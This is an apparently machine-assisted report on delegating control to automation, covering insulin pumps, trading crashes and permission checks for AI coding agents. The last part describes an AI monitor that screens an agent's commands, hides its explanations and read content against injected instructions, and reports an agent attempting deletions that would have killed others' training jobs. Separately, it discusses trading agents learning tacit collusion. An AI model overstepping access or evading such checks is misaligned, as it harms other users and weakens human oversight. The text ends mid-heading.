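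Some of the highest figures for time in automated mode leave out people who refuse it. *Real-World Evidence Analysis of a Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Alwan, Wilinska and colleagues, 2023) found that users of the phone app CamAPS FX spent a median of 94.7% of the time in closed loop, but it excluded anyone who used closed loop less than 30% of the time. That filter would have removed many of the 670G patients.

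Newer pumps still have alarms. *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* (Everett, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes at a large American health system. Among the 515 who used automation on most days, 49% had alarms several times a day, compared with 32% of people who had only a glucose sensor. Some 36% of the automation users often or always ignored alarms, compared with 20% of the sensor-only group. A safety case that relies on an alarm to bring the user back should use the 36% figure rather than assume that users always respond. However, only 18% of the people invited replied, and people annoyed by alarms may have been more likely to do so.

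### Glucose control in and out of automated mode

Patients who spend more time in automated mode have better glucose control. In the study by Duffus and colleagues, an extra 8.6 hours a day in Auto Mode was associated with 5 more percentage points of time in range. If the relationship is linear, moving from no automation to 24 hours a day would add about 14 points.

Part of that is a selection effect, meaning the people or hours in automated mode were different to begin with. Someone who calibrates her sensor on time and replaces it promptly will stay in Auto Mode longer, and she probably also remembers her meal doses. The 670G also left Auto Mode if glucose stayed very high for too long, so poor control could cause time in manual mode as well as result from it.

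Comparing the same people before and after they switch to automation removes some of these differences. Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes* for 213 adults in London who had switched to one of three current systems.

| System (users) | Time in range, before | Time in range, after | Median time below range, before | Median time below range, after |
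|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic 780G (38) | 52.0% | 73.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Tandem Control-IQ (81) | 59.3% | 67.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Omnipod 5 (94) | 51.9% | 67.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The study used each patient's latest four weeks in which the sensor was on more than 70% of the time, at least three months after starting, so it excludes anyone who gave up early. The systems also use different sensors, and Khan and colleagues warn against ranking the systems on these results.

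Randomised trials avoid selection bias by assigning the automated pump at random. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* pooled ten such trials with 786 young people and found that automation added 11.5 percentage points of time in range, or about 2.8 hours a day. The gain was 19.7 points at night and 8.5 points during the day, when users eat, exercise and give their own doses. Time spent with low glucose fell by only 0.32 points, or about five minutes a day.

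So the estimate of 14 points from the Auto Mode data wasn't wildly wrong, although the agreement may be luck. The trials also gave patients more help than an ordinary clinic would. One trial participant interviewed for *What training and support do people need* expected more people to give up without that help.

Dangerous episodes are too rare for most trials to measure. *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (Karges, Rosenbauer et al., 2025) compared 7,088 young people who used closed loops with 6,834 who had a pump and sensor but adjusted the insulin themselves. The study weighted the groups to make them similar at the start.

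| | Closed loop | Manual adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 64% | 52% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia, per 100 patient-years | 5.59 | 6.63 |
| Hypoglycaemic coma, per 100 patient-years | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Ketoacidosis, per 100 patient-years | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Ketoacidosis where HbA1c was 8.5% or higher | 5.25 | 1.53 |

The difference in severe hypoglycaemia could be chance. Based on the other figures, 10,000 young people using closed loops for a year would have 29 fewer comas and 78 more cases of ketoacidosis. Perhaps people who trust the automation check themselves less often, or perhaps clinics gave closed loops to more patients who already tended to miss doses, and the weighting didn't fully capture this. The German Center for Diabetes Research's *Type 1 Diabetes* (2025) reports the researchers' advice to test for ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis, when glucose control may be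 failing.

A review of trials in children, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, reports that investigators consistently attributed ketoacidosis to failed infusion sets (the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body) or to patients not using the device as instructed, not to the algorithm. This distinction is useful to engineers, but the safety case must still include those episodes because it has to cover the pump as people actually use it.

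### Manual mode, adjustable targets and home-built systems

For *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults*, Hjortdahl, Årsand and Joakimsen (2026) interviewed five physically active 780G users in Norway about keeping control. Users are supposed to set a higher glucose target an hour or two before exercise, so that less insulin is active when they start. This doesn't help someone who decides on the spot to cycle home. Some switched to manual mode for exercise because the algorithm reacted too slowly, and others took the pump off. One user had low glucose three or four times a day after moving to a more active job, until she turned automation off.

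The same pump also sometimes stops users from giving as much insulin as they want. One interviewee would have signed a document to be allowed more, saying "I know it, I can take the responsibility". Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the interviewees were well educated and had fairly good glucose control, so not every exit from automated mode should be treated as carelessness.

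CamAPS FX gives users more control without requiring them to leave automated mode. They can set its glucose target anywhere from 80 to 198 mg/dL, and can choose a different one for each half-hour of the day. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* (Ware, Bergford and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 8,604 users. With targets below 90 mg/dL, time in range was 81% and the median time spent low was 4.5%. With targets of 180 mg/dL or more, the figures were 54% and 0.8%. Selection also complicates these results. Very young children spent more of the night low on the highest targets than on the next highest, possibly because parents chose the highest setting on nights when they already feared a low.

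Other users build their own systems. In 2015, patients and their families released OpenAPS, free software that controls an existing insulin pump, and the phone apps AndroidAPS and Loop followed. People who build these systems delegate as much as 780G users do, but they decide what the algorithm may do. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* notes that no regulator oversaw OpenAPS, because each user assembled their own. In 2023, however, the FDA cleared a version of Loop from the non-profit Tidepool.

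Home-built systems did better in early comparisons. In one study covered by *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use*, 30 people using them kept their glucose in range 78.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for 38 users of the 670G. But people willing to assemble their own pump controller are probably unusually careful about their diabetes, so these comparisons may overstate the benefit of the systems themselves.

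The CREATE trial (Burnside et al., 2022) removed that advantage by randomly assigning 97 children and adults in New Zealand to either an open-source system based on AndroidAPS or a pump and sensor without automation. After 24 weeks, time in range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% without it, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis.

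This is good evidence that the algorithm works for people who would never have built it. However, the trial had fewer than 50 people using the system for about half a year, far too few to measure emergencies that affect a few in every hundred patients each year. The researchers also supplied the system, so the trial didn't test the mistakes people make when they assemble one themselves. In a separate study, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, 3% of 558 Loop users said they had stopped using the system within six months, but another 11% stopped sending data for unknown reasons.

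### What can go wrong at the switch to manual

In manual mode, a pump uses background rates that the patient and her doctor programmed earlier. Those rates may be badly out of date, because the algorithm has been compensating for every change in her needs since then. Suppose the programmed rate is 1 unit an hour, but she has become more active and now needs 0.7. Over eight hours of sleep, she would get 2.4 units too many. If one unit lowers her glucose by about 50 mg/dL, as in the median Omnipod 5 user's settings, the excess could eventually lower it by 120 mg/dL.

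Insulin already in the body is a more immediate danger. Suppose her glucose is 250 and her target is 110. A simple calculation gives a dose of 2.8 units. But if the algorithm has already given extra insulin for the same high reading, and 1.2 units of it have yet to act, she needs only 1.6. The full dose would lower her glucose to 50, well into hypoglycaemia. The opposite can happen after exercise. If the pump suspended insulin for an hour, she has less in her body than usual, and her glucose may rise even after a normal dose.

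A manufacturer should show that the pump's dose calculator counts automatic insulin as well as manual doses, and that it keeps that total when the pump changes mode. The manufacturer also needs a plan for sensor failure, because the user then loses both automation and glucose readings.

Mistaken doses occur in automated mode too. Ware and colleagues report 11 cases of severe hypoglycaemia in more than 500,000 days of use, seven of which appeared to result from users giving themselves too much insulin. Some people also deceive the algorithm by entering food they haven't eaten to get more insulin, or by leaving out snacks they eat during exercise to avoid extra insulin. The pump then calculates later doses from false information. Blocking large manual doses would prevent some overdoses but encourage more false meal entries.

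Of the 13 cases of ketoacidosis that Ware and colleagues report, six happened while the closed loop was not running. If the loop was off for 5% to 10% of the time, ketoacidosis was roughly 8 to 16 times as frequent per hour with it off as with it on. Switching off may have raised the risk by less than that, because a failed pump or an illness can both stop the automation and cause ketoacidosis, much as sun glare can end automated driving and make the road more dangerous. The cases came from reports to the company, which probably miss some.

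None of these studies measured whether people get worse at dosing by hand after years of automation. One of the Norwegian users found manual mode hard after getting used to automated mode, and the fall in doctors' unaided detection of bowel growths gives some reason to expect a loss of skill. A clinic could check by asking patients to spend an occasional day in manual mode with the sensor's alarms on, then comparing their results with those from their first months on a pump.

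American rules partly address users who leave automated mode. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that the 670G's approval included manual delivery at rates the user selects and rested on a three-month trial in 124 people with no control group. In 2019 the FDA created a device class for algorithms that work with different pumps and sensors. Their makers must show in a human factors study that the intended users can operate the device safely. They must also show that treatment stays safe when the connection to the pump or sensor fails. The agency can require data collection after release. It would need that data to learn how lost practice affects users, because a study of new users can't show how well they will dose by hand five years later.

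## Automated and human traders in one market

Coupling is strong in trading because a firm that switches off its software withdraws offers to buy and sell that other people depend on, whereas an insulin pump user who returns to manual dosing puts almost nobody else at risk. The clearest example of strong coupling is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

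### How the crash unfolded

The standard account is a joint report by the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length and add their own analysis of trading in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index.

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous. The group delegated the sale to a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to the regulators, the same group had once made a similar sale using manual trading and programs that took account of price. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared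 with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells continuously and holds contracts only briefly, were among the first buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. These firms could not absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts, so they soon resold what they had bought, often to one another. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

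This trading increased the volume that the sell program used to set its pace. Suppose the program sold 1,000 contracts and each changed hands five times before reaching a buyer who kept it. That would add 5,000 trades to the volume, and the program would respond by selling another 450 contracts. If each changed hands 12 times, the program would sell another 1,080, so each round of selling would be larger than the last until the program had sold all 75,000.

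By 2:45:28, buyers' orders in the E-mini had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds because the next trades could have moved the price too far. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange restarted trading with an auction like the one that opens each day. E-mini prices stabilised and soon began to rise.

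Many individual shares kept falling. The regulators found that trading firms' systems had paused automatically after the sudden price moves so staff could check what was happening. Some firms then resumed trading, some offered worse prices, and many withdrew completely. Others traded by hand, but with volume up nearly tenfold, they could keep up with only some of the shares they normally covered.

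With so few buyers left, some sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as one cent that nobody expected to trade at. Many of the orders came from ordinary investors who had told their brokers to sell if a share fell to a chosen price, an instruction called a stop-loss order. An investor who had asked to sell a $40 share if it fell to $36 might have received $10. She had delegated the timing of the sale, though she may have thought of herself as trading by hand.

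Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices. The exchanges cancelled these trades but let the others stand, so a seller who had lost 58% did not get her shares back.

Cancellation could also hurt firms that had bought during the crash. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 shares at $15 and sold them at $35 as the price recovered. If the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would have sold shares it didn't own and might have to buy them at $40, losing $5,000 instead of making $20,000. The exchanges chose the 60% threshold only after the crash, so firms had good reason to stay out of the market during it. The exchanges have since set clearer thresholds in advance.

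### The dispute over the cause

The sell program, which the regulators treated as the trigger, can't be the whole explanation, because it sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall and the remaining 40,000 or so afterwards, while prices were recovering. Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen which found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. This contradicts the data company Nanex's argument that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers. To explain the fall, Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Traders normally buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, which spreads selling pressure across both markets.

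Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' purchases and price changes was the same during the crash as on the previous three days. This is evidence that their software did not start behaving differently, but it doesn't show that the software was harmless, because a strategy that is harmless on an ordinary day can still worsen a crash. These traders normally bought as prices rose and sold as they fell. Shortly before the five-second pause, they rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts while prices fell further.

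Encyclopedia.pub reports that American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with 22 criminal counts in 2015. He had used software for "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He later pleaded guilty, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", which still seems right. A large seller that ignored price is a plausible trigger, but the most extreme share prices are hard to explain without the missing buyers.

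### When many firms stop at once

A firm that pauses its software during a crash is usually being sensible, because its price data may be wrong and it may be unable to resell what it buys. But suppose ten firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares at close to $40, and someone places an order to sell 3,000 at any price. If one firm pauses, the seller still gets about $40 a share for all 3,000. If eight pause, she sells 2,000 at that price, and the other 1,000 may go for a cent each.

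Each withdrawal also makes the next more likely. Ten firms would buy an average of 300 of the 3,000 shares each, but if two were left, each would have to buy its full 1,000 while prices were falling. The last firms therefore have the strongest reason to leave.

A firm could have good evidence that its automatic pause protects it, while regulators have equally good evidence that such pauses make a crash worse. Testing one firm's system at a time would miss this wider effect. Firms could reduce it by setting their pauses at different price levels, or by offering to buy fewer shares at lower prices before they stop trading. But a firm that keeps trading longer takes on extra risk for everyone else's benefit, so few will do it voluntarily.

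### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, staff at the American broker Knight Capital could not quickly stop a faulty program. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how an error in installing software cost the firm more than $460 million.

The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had counted the shares traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 its technicians installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch, but one technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

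When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without counting how many shares it had already traded. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's program made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

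Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold short. If these positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million within the first second, and even an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds. With that limit, Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses were proportional to the positions.

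The SEC also found that Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting this one would have interrupted legitimate customer orders, since it handled at least 1% of all US share trading. That may have made staff hesitate, which is a good reason to set the rule before an emergency. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

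Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant, according to the SEC (2013). The trading loss, which hurt the firm much more, pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Other investors could not avoid the effects by trading manually. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some people got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

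Stopping Knight's program sooner would have helped almost everyone, because the program was sending orders nobody wanted. But many of the firms that paused in 2010 had been supplying bids the market needed. A firm's stop procedure should therefore distinguish a malfunctioning program from one that is working properly in a frightening market.

### Limits, stop controls and trading halts

Regulators and exchanges now rely on three kinds of control.

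| Control | What it does | Whose orders it affects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order is sent | Block orders that are too large, badly priced or repeated | Orders sent through one broker or firm | Loose limits, or warnings that staff can dismiss |
| Stop control, or "kill switch" | Cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones | One firm's, or one program's | Someone has to use it in time, unless it is automatic |
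| Trading halt | Pauses trading in one security or the whole market | Everyone's | People who need to sell have to wait |

Of the three, only a limit applied before an order is sent can prevent the first bad trade, and it is useful for manual orders too. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to a program that sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. Having a person approve the order added almost no protection, but a firm limit on order size would have protected the bank.

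A stop control is for faults that get past these limits. It works best if it triggers automatically at a preset loss or position. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the cause. After waiting orders are cancelled, the firm still holds the shares it has already bought, so someone has to decide how to sell them without causing another fall.

A trading halt stops every firm at once, so no firm has to absorb all the selling while others have stopped, and buyers have time to return. A person placing orders by hand also gets time to think. The market-wide halt did not take effect in 2010 because it required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell only about 9%. US exchanges now pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

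Exchanges also adopted trading pauses for individual shares soon after the crash. They later added price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of a band, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

The five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging evidence for halts, but it is only one case. In testimony after the crash, CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, pointed out that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause while the share market kept falling. The company was defending its own mechanism, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pause. Its comparison still shows the drawback of halting only one market. In a later statement, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits across all share markets.

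Halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times, often in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders could not easily calculate what a fund was worth while some of its shares were not trading. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a full-day closure after 7%. Both were triggered on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system. One likely reason is that the thresholds were so close together that investors rushed to sell after the first halt, before the market closed for the day. Thresholds need to be high enough that ordinary bad days rarely reach them, and far enough apart that the first halt does not prompt a rush to sell.

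### Who is responsible for an automated order

Under the US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, the broker that connects to the exchange is responsible for the controls, even when a customer directs her own trading through that connection. The broker must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look mistaken or duplicated. It must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying, which the SEC considered insufficient.

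The EU's MiFID II directive and a detailed 2017 regulation put the main duty on the firm that trades by algorithm. The firm must test its algorithms, set limits on orders and be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange must also check and control their trading. A trading firm remains fully responsible for meeting these requirements even if it buys its software from somebody else.

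The US rule applies to brokers with market access, so its limits cover both manual and automated orders. The main EU duty applies when a firm uses an algorithm. The US approach has an advantage in a market with both human and automated traders, because a firm can't avoid the limits by having a person type the orders. The EU rules are more explicit about stop controls. Under both systems, a regulator can act against a firm for poor controls without first deciding whether a person or a program caused a particular loss, which is much simpler than dividing the blame for a car crash between driver and software.

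### How people trade when algorithms may be present

People may trade differently just because they expect algorithms to be trading too. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, tested this in a laboratory market. Six people traded an asset for 15 rounds. It paid a random dividend each round, averaging 24 units of experimental money, so it was worth 360 units at the start and 24 less after each round. Participants had a table of these values, but such markets often produce bubbles, in which people pay far more than the asset is worth until the price collapses near the end.

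Farjam and Kirchkamp showed every participant the same description of an algorithmic trader, a word cloud of terms that earlier participants had used. They told one group that only humans would trade, and another that an algorithm might take part. Some people in the second group traded only with other humans, so the researchers could compare 12 all-human markets where people knew there was no algorithm with 12 where they thought there might be one. Bubbles were clearly smaller when people thought an algorithm might be trading.

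One possible explanation is that people expected algorithms to trade rationally and saw less chance of reselling an overpriced asset to somebody foolish. Anyone measuring the effect of real trading software should account for this, because if a market becomes calmer after algorithms arrive, part of the improvement may come from humans trading differently. That part could disappear if people learn that the algorithms make mistakes too.

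The finding may not generalize. In a 2023 experiment, Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat found that announcing that algorithms might be present did not affect how accurate prices were. The results may differ because traders in their market had opportunities for risk-free profit, whereas betting against a bubble is risky.

*Humans in Charge of Trading Robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a real mixed population by letting participants start, stop or replace trading robots at any time while also trading by hand. Bubbles were as large and as frequent as in markets with only manual trading, according to the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*. In early rounds, the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, and there were flash crashes and sudden price surges that did not occur under manual trading.

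The early trouble may mean that people needed practice with the robots, which would be a reason to introduce trading software gradually and with tight limits. The experiment also suggests that letting users take back control isn't enough to make a market stable.

### Investors who override automated advice

Investors can also override software that chooses investments for them. Ge, Zheng, Tian and Liao studied this in *Human–Robot Interaction* (2021), using records from a large Chinese platform where people lent to individual borrowers. Lenders could pick loans themselves or let an automated adviser do it, and could change at any time how much they used the adviser.

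Lenders tended to change their use of the adviser in response to its recent results, and these changes often made performance worse. A lender who cuts back after each month with a few defaults may be reacting mostly to bad luck. Lenders who had more defaults when choosing loans by hand were less likely to adopt the adviser. As with the first automated insulin pumps, the people with the most to gain seem to have been the least likely to delegate.

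These lenders had actual money at stake, unlike participants in most experiments on algorithm aversion. But they chose when to intervene rather than being randomly assigned to do so, and may have intervened when loans were already becoming riskier. Using the adviser less could also be sensible if the platform itself were about to fail, as many Chinese lending platforms did.

### AI trading agents

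Trading agents built on language models can read news and explain their decisions, but there is still little public evidence about them. In late 2025 the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. In just over two weeks, two made money and the other four lost between about 30% and 63%. Skill can't be separated from luck in a single short contest, and all six models are now out of date. But the results varied so widely that a user could not have relied on the average.

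Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models into the same kind of laboratory market that Farjam and Kirchkamp used. The models kept prices closer to the asset's true value than people usually do, and produced only small bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than those of humans. That similarity could be dangerous in a real market, where many agents built on the same model might all sell or stop trading at once.

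In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji found another risk that appears only when agents trade together. They simulated agents that learned by trial and error, could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. The agents still learned to trade less aggressively and made higher profits than they would have under competition. In some simulations, each agent held back because aggressive trading by one set off aggressive trading by the others. In others, the agents abandoned aggressive strategies after a few unlucky results.

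The study used fairly simple learning programs in an artificial market, so it doesn't show that real trading agents collude. If they did, it would cost other traders money, including those who trade by hand. Order limits and trading halts would probably not catch the collusion, because each order could be an ordinary size and prices would not have to move suddenly.

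## Developers who approve each action and developers who do not

AI coding agents use language models to complete programming tasks by editing files, running commands and connecting to other services. A developer who works with one may approve or reject dozens or even hundreds of actions a day, whereas the Citigroup trader made a single bad decision in dismissing a pop-up that listed 711 warnings. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published detailed figures on how much its users delegate and how well they catch dangerous actions.

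Coupling in software depends on what an agent can access. A mistake in a private copy of the code mostly harms the person who delegated, but an agent with access to a shared computing cluster can harm everyone who uses it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at the company that tried to delete things in a way that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check blocked the deletions. If colleagues owned any of those jobs, approving every action of their own agents would not have protected them.

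### How an agent asks permission

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. It can read the project's files without asking. With manual approval, it pauses before running a command that changes something and shows her the command. She can allow it once, tell the agent not to ask about such commands again, or refuse, in which case the agent often looks for another way to finish the task. Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, describes settings that change how often this happens. These are the main choices:

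| Setting | What the agent does without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Reads project files and runs commands that only read | The user approves or rejects each one |
| Standing permissions | Whatever the user's rules allow, such as running the project's tests | Depends on the user's other rules and settings |
| Auto mode | Reads files, and edits most files inside the project | A second AI model allows or blocks most of them |
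| Bypass | Almost everything | A few actions, such as some sweeping deletions, still trigger a request or a refusal |

Standing permissions can be much broader than they look. A rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything, because it can write whatever program it needs. Auto mode therefore suspends such rules.

The model that checks actions in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might make a dangerous command sound reasonable, or the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker could have hidden instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first pass that flags anything suspicious and a slower second pass that reviews only what the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, the two passes together blocked 0.4% of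 harmless actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, tracked how people's habits differ with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops.)

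Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since somebody who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt. But people most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous command was not among the common reasons listed. People may also interrupt too late, because a command can delete a database before anyone has finished reading it.

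Part of the rise from 20% to 40% may also be a selection effect, since a developer who disliked delegating and stopped using the tool after 30 sessions never joins the experienced group. And because manual approval was the default at the time, some new users may have preferred automatic approval from the start but not yet found the setting.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic, but they rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

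The company suggests that many users approve by reflex. Researchers call this approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up. The 97% figure is weak evidence for it, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests. The contrast with plans is better evidence, since it shows that users push back when they have something substantial to read. But people can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. To measure inattention, researchers need to know what people do when a request is dangerous.

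### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. Auto mode's check then judged the same commands. The totals that Anthropic published give this breakdown:

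| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. The testers missed about 86%, which is worse than the four in five missed by the hypothetical bored reviewer described at the start. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the share blocked only from 89% to 89.6%.

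Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain this decline, though it could also be partly a selection effect if testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers were already approving about 83% of dangerous commands early in the session. They may have brought the habit of approving requests from their jobs, or not understood the commands.

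The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no data to lose. A developer whose customer database was at stake would probably check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. It's unclear which effect was larger, though either would have to be very large to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

Anthropic also chose the dangerous commands and sells the product whose check did better. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Tests by outside researchers have had mixed results. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that the check missed many actions outside the user's request and blocked many permitted ones.

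People did much better in a smaller experiment with a different design. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In a second group, where a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the user, people blocked 53.9%.

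Several differences could explain why these participants blocked actions so much more often than the 1,053 testers. The requests described each action in plain language, the day included only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved a refusal. Dangerous requests are much rarer in ordinary coding, so developers have less reason to expect one. Yan also counted some actions that users may have welcomed. For example, 88% of the participants who reviewed each action allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

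A third group could set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Most wanted to keep the decision for themselves, and the group chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, but this did little to stop unrequested actions. They approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that reached them, and overall they blocked only about 40%.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, drawn from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, meaning damage at least comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity.

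These users chose their own mode, and Anthropic was advising them to review high-stakes work themselves, so those who followed the advice would have put their riskiest work in the manual group. Broad standing permissions may also have let some commands run in manual sessions without a request for approval, whereas auto mode would have ignored those permissions. Any resulting harm would be evidence against loose permissions rather than against approving each action. Selection could also make auto mode look worse, because people use it for longer tasks, which give an agent more chances to do damage.

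Comparing only flagged sessions can also make two equally dangerous modes look different. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. The difference would come entirely from how many harmless sessions the systems flagged. A safety case needs the rate of harm across all sessions, preferably with users randomly assigned to a mode.

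### The average user and the deliberate refuser

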